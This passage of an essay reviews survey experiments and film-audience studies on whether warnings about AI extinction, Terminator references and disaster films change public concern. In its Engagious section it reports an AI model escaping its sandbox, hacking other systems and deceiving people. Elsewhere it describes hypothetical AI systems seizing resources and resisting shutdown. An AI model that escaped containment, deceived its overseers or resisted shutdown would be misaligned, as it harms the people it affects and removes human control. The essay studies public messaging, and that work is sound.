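Only AI Impacts had anything like a control group, so the other studies cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of answering the same question twice. People who see the question again just after watching a video about extinction can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Some people also change their answers for no particular reason. In the AI Impacts survey, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged, so many of the changes offset each other.

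The Observatory also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years. After seeing an item, 40% of participants in the first test added AI to their list or moved it up. This is weak evidence of persuasion, since anyone who has just read an article about AI will have AI in mind. The answers people gave beforehand are more informative. Only 6.9% of participants in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023 named AI. Most of them had presumably heard of *The Terminator*, so knowing about the film had not led many people to name AI.

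In the second test, items from more trusted outlets generally had more effect. More than 80% of the participants who saw items from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time* had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55 to 62% for Fox News. On a scale from 0 to 10, concern rose by 1.5 points after the *Economist* and CNN items, and by 0.7 and 0.9 after the two Fox items. But trust can't be the whole explanation, because an essay by Yudkowsky in *Time* raised the average estimate by 11 points, the most of any item, while another *Time* article raised it by about 4. Yudkowsky's essay is exceptionally blunt and predicts that everyone will die, so its effect is evidence against the idea that people automatically reject such warnings. However, only 50 people read each item, so chance could account for much of the difference between items.

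#### Newcomers and experts

At Harvard, estimates rose most among the people who knew least about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

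Everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in its title, and on average they already put the risk at about 50%. Even the newcomers probably differed from people who would never go to such a talk. Soares was also the speaker and a co-author of the study. The survey was anonymous, which reduced any pressure to agree with him but could not remove it.

An experiment on AI experts is consistent with the smaller changes among well-informed people. The experts showed a slight trend towards more concern after reading texts on AI safety, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the data were too weak to establish an effect. People who have heard an argument before learn less from it the next time, and the same applies to references to *The Terminator*, which nearly every listener already knows.

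The Harvard survey also measured agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Like the easy poll questions, this question did not require anyone to give up another priority, so the answers don't show whether the people who left the hall more convinced cared more about AI than about rent.

#### Counterarguments and expert opinion

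In an early round of the AI Impacts survey, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. When the team removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. In public debate somebody usually replies, so a test of an unopposed message probably overstates its effect. The Harvard audience heard objections and still became more worried on average, but the book's author was on stage to answer them.

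The argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts survey. Participants were told that experts put the risk at around 5%, while the median estimate in the survey was 11%, so many had good reason to lower their estimates. Advocates often quote a figure like this to show that the danger is serious, but it may reassure people who feared something worse.

#### A packet of alarming articles

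*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that ran from January to May 2026. In it, 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles about AI catastrophes and other serious harms. One extract compared the future power of AI with that of nuclear weapons. After reading the packet, people had less confidence in safety testing and thought AI was worse for society.

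For the first result, the researchers calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had an effect than if it had none. The corresponding figure for safety testing was 37, but that result is less secure because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading. The questions about humans losing control of AI had the same problem, and their result was inconclusive. A packet can therefore make people think worse of AI without clearly making them more afraid of a takeover.

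The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI that either described how models "think" and make decisions or referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. The label "killer robots" similarly had little effect in Carpenter's survey.

### Whether examples make people more concerned

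Examples are a simple way to make an abstract danger concrete. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes an October 2025 experiment by Clearer Thinking on 16 concerns about AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence. The team randomly assigned 200 Americans to read a one-sentence definition of each concern. Another 203 read the same definitions followed by a longer description with examples. Everyone then rated their concern from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

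The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. With about 200 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.2 standard deviations to be significant. The average advantage of stories over facts in earlier research is smaller, so this experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference is therefore too strong.

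The description of superintelligence asked readers to imagine a billion AI systems, each cleverer than the cleverest person, whose inventor had told them to make as much money as possible. The systems might take over every resource on Earth to do this, and they would stop anyone from switching them off, because that would mean making less money. The scenario illustrated instrumental convergence without invoking Skynet. Superintelligence ranked only thirteenth of the 16 concerns, but the published comparison of short and long texts averages all 16 together, so it does not show this scenario's effect.

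The other descriptions mostly used real cases, such as scammers who clone a child's voice to ask the parents for money. Many readers would already have known of similar cases, and three quarters of participants said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. An example probably has more effect when it describes something people did not think could happen.

### Whether worry about extinction crowds out other worries

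Some critics of extinction warnings accept that the warnings raise concern and consider that a problem. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editorial also called fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive". On this view, if people spent their time worrying about a takeover, they would pay less attention to bias, misinformation and job losses.

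This is a version of an older idea, the finite pool of worry, which holds that people can worry only so much, so a new fear displaces an old one. Elke Weber used it to help explain why concern about climate change might fall when people start worrying about something else, such as the economy. If the idea is right, a message about extinction should make people take present harms less seriously.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. Each treatment group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had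 ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

They then asked whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

| Effect of headlines about existential risk | First test | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
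| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Compared with the control group. The first test of capability was in the first experiment, and the first tests of likelihood and impact were in the second. After correction for the large number of tests, only +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 are statistically significant.*

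The headlines made an existential catastrophe seem more plausible, and most of the changes for present harms were also increases. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the impact of present harms fits the idea of a finite pool. That fall narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. The results of that experiment are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points.

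This is good evidence against the complaint that a few headlines about extinction make people dismiss the present harms of AI. Clearer Thinking's survey supports the same conclusion. People who were more concerned about one of the 16 issues tended to be more concerned about all the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Part of this may reflect a general tendency to give high or low ratings. But if worries regularly displaced each other, some correlations should have been negative, and none were. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, makes the general case.

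The experiments are a less complete test of the finite pool of worry, because people can judge that AI can cause job losses without worrying about them. Both kinds of harm also come from AI, so an alarming headline about one may make people more suspicious of the technology. A better test would check whether headlines about AI reduce worry about something unrelated, such as crime or climate change.

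Hoes and Gilardi's results support advocates who want to mention extinction as well as present harms. But even if people can worry about any number of risks, newspapers and legislatures can prioritize only a few, and the results do not show that editors or legislators have time for both.

Participants rated existential outcomes as less likely than present harms but about equal to them in impact, which is less encouraging for advocates. People who had thought through what extinction means might be expected to rate its impact far higher. The scale stopped at 10, which left little room for higher ratings, but the result also fits research showing that people respond weakly to very large numbers.

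### The Hugging Face break-in and the Engagious focus groups

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave advocates a story about AI escaping control. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception.

Advocates had long used invented examples, such as Yudkowsky's paperclip maker, to explain why an AI might deceive people, but now they had a real example.

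Engagious, a research firm, happened to be testing messages about AI at the time. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August. In these dial tests, participants listened to a script and turned a dial up or down to show their reaction to each part. The script moved from current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to future catastrophes and then to rules that could prevent them.

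In July the script supported its warning of catastrophe by saying that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried too. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August the full extent of the break-in had become public, so Engagious replaced the reference to the three executives with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people who might have dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering now found them plausible.

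Participants in August also began to mention films and television programmes, including *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Maximum Overdrive* and *Star Trek*. They also took the danger more seriously, which suggests that the association with films did not make them laugh it off. But the new script included a line acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. That line may have prompted people to name films, and may also have helped to persuade them by admitting what they were already thinking, as skluug and Garlasco recommend. The focus groups cannot separate the effect of the Hollywood line from that of the break-in.

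The rounds also differed in other ways. Engagious had replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored better, and news about AI had continued in the meantime. Engagious does not report the number of participants or their dial scores, and small groups whose members hear one another's reactions are not a substitute for a randomised experiment. The finding is still a valuable lead because the company had not expected to need a real incident. It had planned to gain people's trust by talking about present harms and then introduce catastrophe.

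One plausible reason the break-in worked better with conservatives than the executives did is that listeners only have to believe it happened to be alarmed by it. To accept a warning from Altman, they have to believe he is sincere, and in the later Politico poll a quarter of Americans thought such warnings were marketing. Listeners who are alarmed by the break-in can still reject the next step, from agents that attack a website to agents that kill everyone.

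Internet searches suggest that other incidents also attract attention that warnings do not. Trippenbach and colleagues compared Google searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from 2021 to 2025. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level and searches for "AI regulation" barely moved. In August 2025, newspapers reported that a 16-year-old in California had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. These searches don't measure support for a law, and lawsuits and official letters about chatbots from around the same time may also have contributed to the rise. An incident also raises interest mainly in the kind of harm it involves, which in this case was unrelated to extinction.

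#### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

Participants in the July groups supported the policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so persuading people about extinction looks less necessary. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, an emergency off switch and tighter controls on chip exports. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals also liked the rules, but in August some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

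National polls show similarly broad support for safety rules. When support is already this broad, making people more afraid of extinction can't add many supporters. It might make existing supporters care enough to vote on the issue or write to a senator, but dial tests don't measure that effect.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope to get such rules in a different way. They argue that anger about chatbots' effects on children could lead to independent audits, safety testing before release and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophe. Their model is environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. They admit that such a campaign might produce only parental controls. Whether a rule against one harm also reduces the other depends on what it requires. An age limit for chatbots, for example, would not stop AI agents from breaking into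 another company's computers.

### AI 2027 and other invented scenarios

The best-known invented scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company's AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, and in one of the two endings the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as a scenario that feels unrealistic to the public, but they did not show it to anybody. No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading it changes the public's beliefs, priorities or support for policies.

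Fans' reactions don't show whether the scenario persuaded anyone. A video version on YouTube drew an overwhelmingly positive response, but viewers had chosen to watch it, and people can enjoy a video without changing their opinions. The scenario did not cause a mass movement, but this doesn't show that it had no effect, because very few messages of any kind cause one.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small experiment posted on LessWrong, used an invented crisis. It asked 42 people from the site's Telegram channel to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being an American president whose advisers report a Chinese breakthrough in AI. The scenario may have made cooperation seem more likely, but an experiment with about 21 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.9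 standard deviations or more, several times the effect of a typical message. The participants also regularly read a site that discusses AI risk, and the questions were about diplomacy, not the danger from AI.

The nearest good evidence therefore comes from other subjects, such as Ashkinaze and colleagues' scenarios about satellites and medical training. Their personal stories mainly raised the lowest scores, so fewer people felt that the issue had very little to do with them. If that also holds for AI, an invented scenario might engage people who had never thought about the danger but have little effect on those already worried. The smaller changes among experienced members of the Harvard audience are consistent with this.

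### A trial of film references, invented scenarios and incident stories

None of these tests compares the three kinds of story directly, but a fairly ordinary survey experiment could. Everyone except a control group would read the same central explanation: an AI agent with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, a sufficiently capable one could cause a catastrophe, and a proposed law would require independent safety tests. The researchers would present it in three ways:

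- as a plain explanation with no story;
- through an invented scenario about a fictional company in the near future;
- through an account of the Hugging Face break-in.

Half of the readers of each version would also see one sentence about *The Terminator*, explaining that Skynet attacks because its operators try to shut it down. This makes six groups, and a seventh would read an unrelated text of the same length. Comparing the groups would show what mentioning the film adds to each kind of message, and it would separate the effects of the two changes that Engagious made at once.

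The texts should be equally long and agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Each should also have several versions by different writers. Otherwise an exceptionally well-written scenario could beat a dull account of the break-in, and readers of the study could mistake a difference in writing quality for a difference between the two kinds of story.

#### How many people it would need

Stories have an average advantage over facts of about 0.14 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, at the usual level of significance, researchers need about this many people in each:

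n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.14² = 800

Seven groups of 800 would then require 5,600 people, roughly half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited in total. The estimate for the film sentence would be more precise, because comparing the 2,400 people who saw it with 2,400 who did not could detect an average effect of about 0.08 standard deviations. But the trial could reliably detect whether the film helps one kind of message more than another only if the difference was about 0.2 standard deviations or larger.

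#### What it should measure

The trial should measure all five outcomes separately:

- **Belief:** the chance of an AI catastrophe by a stated year.
- **Worry:** how often people have worried about it in the past week, asked at a follow-up.
- **Priority:** the two most important issues from a list that includes the economy and health care.
- **Policy support:** a choice between the proposed law, a weaker one and no law.
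- **Action:** a real opportunity to write to a representative or donate part of the payment for taking the survey.

Detecting an effect on action would require the largest sample. If 5% of people who don't see the film sentence write a letter, and 7% of those who see it do, researchers need about 2,200 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Comparing everyone who saw the sentence with everyone who did not would provide just enough people.

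Researchers should also ask participants how ridiculous they found the message and what they think the danger is, since someone who becomes more worried about androids with guns has not learned what the advocate meant to teach. They should ask which forms of protest participants consider justified, because Jones and Paris found that dystopian fiction made violent protest seem more acceptable.

The questions should come only after the message, so that people aren't trying to remember or adjust an earlier answer. Random assignment makes the groups comparable without a survey beforehand. A second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasts. The researchers should publish their predictions in advance, including separate ones for liberals and conservatives and for people who already knew about the break-in. Many more people know about it now than in August, so the incident story may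 be less surprising than it was to Engagious's participants.

If mentioning the film makes people dismiss the danger, belief should be lower among those who saw the sentence, especially when it accompanies the plain explanation. If skluug is right that listeners make the comparison anyway, the sentence should make little difference. The trial could add a group that reads that the danger is "not like *The Terminator*", since many advocates have been telling people this.

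A final group could see only the headlines and choose which message to read, as people do online. Their choices would show whether a film reference attracts more readers.

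## Studies of audiences for films about catastrophe

A survey experiment that measures how people respond to reading one sentence about *The Terminator* can't reproduce the effect of a film that tens of millions of people see within a few weeks and then argue about at work. Researchers have studied the audiences of several such films about other dangers, and their results are the closest available evidence of how a very popular film about AI might affect its audience.

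### The Day After

*The Day After* follows ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri as a crisis in Europe turns into nuclear war. Missiles destroy Kansas City, and the survivors struggle on in the ruins while radiation kills many of them.

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) puts the audience at more than 100 million, nearly two thirds of people watching television at the time. Americans had begun arguing about the film well before the broadcast. According to GBH's *Forty years after the day after* (2023), the Defense Department would help with the production only if the script made clear that the Soviet Union had started the war, and the film-makers refused.

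Schofield and Pavelchak's *Fallout From The Day After* (1989) describes a survey of households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war was more salient to people after the broadcast, and they felt worse about it, but in a passive, depressed way. They thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to. They were also less confident that their political actions could help prevent one. Even so, more of them intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

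Steyaert (1985) had predicted that the film would make viewers less inclined to try to stop nuclear war, because it frightened them without showing a clear way to remove the threat. The loss of confidence fits that reasoning and Witte's model of fear, but the rise in intentions does not. However, an intention is easy to state, and people who have just watched Kansas City destroyed on screen may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they plan to do nothing.

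In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after it. The film hardly changed views on armaments or nuclear war. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new movement. The one surprising change favoured President Reagan, whom many people had expected the film to hurt.

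These findings are compatible because the two teams focused on different outcomes. Schofield and Pavelchak noted that opinion polls had made *The Day After* seem to have no impact because they asked mostly about government policy. The film shows what a nuclear war would do to Kansas, and people on both sides of the arms debate already agreed that such a war would be terrible. Supporters of a nuclear freeze could conclude that the country had too many missiles, and Reagan's supporters that it needed enough to deter an attack. A film about an AI catastrophe could have the same problem, since people equally frightened of one may still disagree about whether to pause AI development or to build a safe system before a rival builds a dangerous one.

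Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also occurred among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the public controversy had its own effect. That is plausible, but three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators also walked out of talks in Geneva on nuclear missiles in Europe, which gave people good reason to worry about nuclear war whether or not they had seen the film. Answering a survey about nuclear war two weeks earlier may also have made people think about it more.

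Powell found, in a master's thesis on the period, that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared, so the film did not start the public's fear. That fear may have helped draw its huge audience.

### The Day After Tomorrow

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a climate scientist warns that global warming could shut down the ocean current that warms the North Atlantic, and the American vice president dismisses him. Giant storms soon bring a new ice age to the northern hemisphere, and the scientist sets out through the snow to rescue his son in New York.

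*The Day After Tomorrow* opened in May 2004, and researchers in the United States, Britain and Germany studied its audiences. Anthony Leiserowitz's *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) used one nationally representative survey from a week before the release and another from four weeks later, with extra interviews of people who had seen the film. His later article, also called *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of people who had not seen the film. Viewers were also more worried, more supportive of climate policy and more likely to say they would change their behaviour, even after adjustment for demographic and political differences.

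Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have a social impact "at scale", but these figures imply a small effect on national opinion. About 10% of Americans saw the film in cinemas. If it caused the whole 11-point difference, it raised national concern by about 1.1 points, not counting any influence on people who heard about it from others.

The 2004 survey also found that many Americans who called themselves concerned about global warming did not actively worry about it. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* suggests this as one reason people expressed so much concern but still gave the issue low priority. Polls on AI that ask how "concerned" people are may overstate worry in the same way.

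#### Filmgoers in Norwich

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned people at a cinema in Norwich before and after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, and obtained 301 complete pairs of answers. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Concern did not change for 61% of people, while 26% became more concerned and 12% less. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film is about neither. There was no clear change in concern about terrorism, poverty or AIDS.

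The film left the Norwich viewers more worried, but they thought climate change was slightly less likely to affect them. On a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 8 (absolutely certain), they rated their chance of experiencing it in their lifetime at 5.55 before the film and 5.32 afterwards, a small but statistically significant change.

When asked what they would now do, 44% of viewers said they already did some things for the climate and would try to do more. Only 2.7% said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government. A viewer in a later focus group complained that the film "kind of finished without telling you what you could actually do". Those who named an action mostly mentioned recycling.

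#### Filmgoers in six German cities

The German study, *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004), was larger. It matched questionnaires from before and after the film for 1,118 people and followed up with some of them by telephone about four weeks later.

| How probable is climate change? | All, before | All, after | Follow-up group, before | Follow-up group, after | Follow-up group, four weeks later |
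|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 42% | 26% | 48 | 30 | 33 |
| Rather probable | 49% | 63% | 44 | 62 | 54 |
| Rather or very improbable | 9% | 11% | 7 | 7 | 12 |

*Answers of 1,103 people, in per cent, and of the 99 in the follow-up group who answered this question each time, in numbers of people. From Reusswig and colleagues.*

Few viewers became sceptics, but many became less certain about climate change, the opposite of what Reusswig and colleagues had expected. They suggest that viewers had thought of climate change as slow warming in distant countries, saw a sudden freeze in New York, and transferred their doubts about the freeze to climate change itself. They call this explanation highly speculative.

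The film may also have changed what people took the question to mean. Someone who had just watched Manhattan freeze might have understood "climate change" as a sudden freeze like that, and sensibly rated it less probable than gradual warming. Similarly, people who are asked about the risk from AI just after a mention of *The Terminator* may be estimating the probability of an android attack.

The doubts did not make the German audience fatalistic. When asked to choose the film's main message, 82% chose that the climate must be saved to avoid a disaster, and about 10% chose that nobody can do anything. Support for stronger German efforts in international climate policy was already high and barely changed, from 80% before the film to 81% after it. After the film, fewer people thought protecting the climate would be fairly cheap and bring economic benefits, and more thought it would be expensive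 but necessary.

#### Which result to believe

The American viewers were more convinced of climate change than other people, while the British and German viewers became less sure of it. This may be partly because nine in ten of the Germans already thought climate change probable before the film started, which left more room for their confidence to fall than to rise.

The methods also differ. The American figures compare viewers with people who did not see the film, and the two groups may already have held different views. The researchers in Norwich and Germany questioned the same people before and after the film, about two hours apart, so other news could not have changed their answers. That makes the fall in belief the more reliable finding. However, neither study had a control group that saw another film, and people may change their answers when they fill in the same questionnaire twice.

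#### False beliefs

Some viewers seem to have accepted the least accurate part of the plot. Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen the film were more likely than those who hadn't to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or bring on a new ice age. Reusswig and colleagues treated the shutdown as a contested possibility but rated the ice age "very improbable/false". When they asked people for an example of what they had learned from the film, 15% mentioned the rapid cold or the ice age and 19% mentioned the role of ocean currents, so the film taught some real science along with the error.

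About 80% of the German viewers thought the film was exaggerated but had a scientific core. It was hard to tell the exaggeration from the science, and a participant in one of the Norwich focus groups said the film would have had more impact if viewers had known how scientific it was. This is a practical reason to follow Yglesias's advice to say which part of *The Terminator* a comparison refers to.

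### Don't Look Up

In *Don't Look Up*, two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy the Earth in about six months, but politicians and television presenters play it down. A plan to mine the comet for profit replaces the plan to deflect it, and almost everyone dies.

In *Don't Look Up*, which Netflix released in December 2021, the comet stands for climate change. The World Economic Forum's *5 key messages in Netflix's 'Don't Look Up'* (2022) explains that the film's title is a slogan representing politicians' excuse for inaction, that the public can't cope with disturbing facts. People streamed the film for a record 150 million hours in a single week.

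Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, analysed a nationally representative survey of 2,045 Americans from April and May 2022. Among both Democrats and Republicans, viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental opinions. But their opinions may have led them to become absorbed, rather than the reverse, as may also have happened with Green and Brock's readers.

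Potential Energy, a group that campaigns on climate change, got a less encouraging result from a survey with over 2,700 responses. Marshall and Lu report in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?* that watching the film made Democrats 1% more supportive of immediate government action, independents 9% more supportive, and Republicans 15% less supportive.

Both results could be true. Republicans who enjoyed the film may have become more supportive of climate policy, while many others may have seen the film as a Hollywood attack on their party and turned against the policy. Republicans who chose to watch would normally be more sympathetic to the film's message than those who avoided it, so self-selection is a less likely explanation for their lower support. Whether chance could explain it depends on how many Republicans watched. If 150 had seen the film and 750 had not, the margin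 of error for the difference would be nearly nine points, too small to account for a 15-point gap. If only 40 had seen it, the margin would be about 16 points, enough to account for the gap.

Liberals and conservatives now disagree about extinction from AI, so a film about it that made one party look foolish might widen their disagreement.

### How self-selection can imitate an effect

A comparison of viewers and non-viewers can show a large difference even when a film has changed nobody's mind. Suppose half the population cares about the environment, and 95% of this half are concerned about global warming, compared with 55% of everyone else. If 15% of the people who care about the environment see a film about climate change, and 5% of the others do, then 85% of viewers will be concerned, compared with 74% of non-viewers.

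The 11-point gap is as large as the one between American viewers and non-viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow*. Adjusting for age, income and party would remove only part of the gap, because people with the same background can differ in how much they care about the environment.

Some films attract a more self-selected audience than others. In Norwich only 5% said they had come because of an interest in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer. In Germany 36% gave interest in the climate as a reason, but some may have said so to please the interviewers, who had told them they worked for a climate research institute. The Norwich team named only their university, not its climate centre. Documentaries with a political message probably attract a more one-sided audience. According to Big Think, very few Republicans went to see Michael Moore's *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which attacked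 President George W. Bush.

Random assignment solves this problem. Bieniek-Tobasco and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,000 people to watch either one of several episodes of *The Years of Living Dangerously*, a documentary television series about climate change, or a control video about diseases that spread from animals. The episodes significantly increased viewers' sense of risk. In separate qualitative research, the team found that the series raised concern but left viewers less confident that they could do anything meaningful, much as *The Day After* had. The drawback of random assignment is that it includes people who would never have chosen to watch, so it measures the effect on the public rather than on a film's actual audience.

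### Publicity and other news

Hart and Leiserowitz tracked visits to six websites about global warming in the spring of 2004. Leiserowitz recounts that traffic was higher from 10 days before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* until 19 days after it. The early visitors came because of trailers, interviews and newspaper arguments about the science, since only the few who had attended previews had seen the film.

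Publicity can make a film's effect look too small as well as too large. If newspaper coverage of a film worries people who never see it, comparing viewers with non-viewers misses that part of its influence. Reusswig and colleagues cite an American count in which *The Day After Tomorrow* received more media coverage than the 2001 report of the UN's climate panel. National surveys before and after a film's release would include the effect of this coverage, but also of everything else that happened between the surveys.

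National trends in worry about global warming are hard to attribute to films. Gallup (2007) reported that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose by ten points between 2004 and 2006 and by another five, to 41%, by March 2007. *The Day After Tomorrow* and Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* both came out in those years, but Hurricane Katrina was also in the news. Worry had also reached 40% in April 2000, before either film existed, and fallen to 33% soon afterwards.

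The problem is worse for AI in 2026. In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, the director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, asks AI executives, researchers and critics what kind of world his child will inherit. *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms*, published by the Center for Humane Technology on 15 September 2026, called the film's streaming release a huge opportunity to improve public understanding. The organisation's founders appear in the film, so they have an interest in its success.

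Also that month, a researcher left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and Amodei called for a slowdown. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) adds that several hacks by AI and other incidents had alarmed people since the film's release earlier in the year. A survey that found Netflix viewers more worried in October than in August could not show whether Roher's film or the news was the cause.

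No published study appears to have measured the effect of *The AI Doc* on its viewers. Researchers could use the Norwich method and question people just before and just after they watch. Attendees at the Harvard talk about AI extinction were questioned this way, and Kestin and Soares report that their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. The talk and *The Day After Tomorrow* differed in subject, audience and almost everything else, so their different results don't show that argument raises belief while spectacle lowers it.

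### How quickly the effects fade

A month after the Norwich survey, Lowe and colleagues held three focus groups with eleven of the filmgoers. The sense of urgency had faded. One person said that such feelings wear off once everyday life takes over. Another expected to stop thinking about the subject until something else brought it up. One viewer had begun recycling more and was still doing it.

Eleven volunteers are too few to show how fast the average viewer's worry declined. They may also have been more interested in the subject than the people who did not turn up, in which case the real decline was probably faster. The extra website traffic lasted less than three weeks after the release, which also suggests a faster decline.

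The doubts in Germany lasted longer. In the follow-up group, 48 people called climate change very probable before the film, 30 did straight after it, and 33 did four weeks later. If worry fades and doubt remains, a film could leave its audience less convinced than before. This is only a possibility, because the evidence combines a small German sample with an even smaller British one, and the Germans gave their last answers by telephone instead of on paper.

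Leiserowitz planned an American survey four months after the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* to look for long-term effects, but his later article gives no results from it. Merry and Payne surveyed people four to five months after *Don't Look Up* came out. They did not measure the same people's opinions right after the film, so their survey cannot show how quickly any effect faded.

Studies that stop after a month also miss images that last for decades, such as the *Terminator* scenes that came to mind for Hungarian students born years after the first two films.

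### Whether The Day After needed living memory

Trippenbach and colleagues do not think a film could make AI risk feel urgent the way *The Day After* did for nuclear war. They say the film affected public opinion and policy because nuclear destruction was not abstract in 1983. Atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people remembered the firebombed cities of the Second World War. Viewers could connect the film to their own lives, which nobody can do with an AI takeover.

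*The Day After* made nuclear war more salient, but Crossen and colleagues found that it neither transformed public opinion on nuclear weapons nor mobilised the public. Whether the film affected policy by depressing Reagan is a separate question.

The argument also implies that more viewers remembered bombing than actually did. Most of the firebombed cities were in Europe and Asia, while the film's audience was American. Someone who was 18 when the war ended was 56 in 1983, so most American adults had been children during the war or had not been born. They knew about Hiroshima mainly from photographs, lessons and other films. Learning about a bombing this way can make the danger more believable, but it is different from living through one.

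Memory also changes too slowly to explain the timing. Americans remembered the war better in 1975 than in 1982, yet Powell dates the peak in their expectations of nuclear war to 1982. Current events explain the peak better. Thousands of Soviet missiles were ready to launch, and politicians discussed them on the evening news, so viewers of *The Day After* could know that the weapons in the film existed without remembering 1945.

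*The Day After Tomorrow* provides some evidence that a film can raise concern about a catastrophe outside living memory. Concern about climate change rose among viewers in Norwich, none of whom had lived through the sudden start of an ice age. Memory may still make a difference. The nuclear and climate studies used different questions, so nobody can say which film had the larger effect, and the lack of any precedent may be one reason the climate film lowered belief.

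The existing studies cannot test the argument properly, because *The Day After* differed from later films in many ways besides having a subject within living memory. It drew a larger audience than any television drama would today, and it aired when nuclear weapons were already in the news. A fairer test would have compared viewers of different ages in 1983. If memories of the war mattered, the film should have affected people in their sixties more than people in their thirties, though age also affects opinions in other ways.

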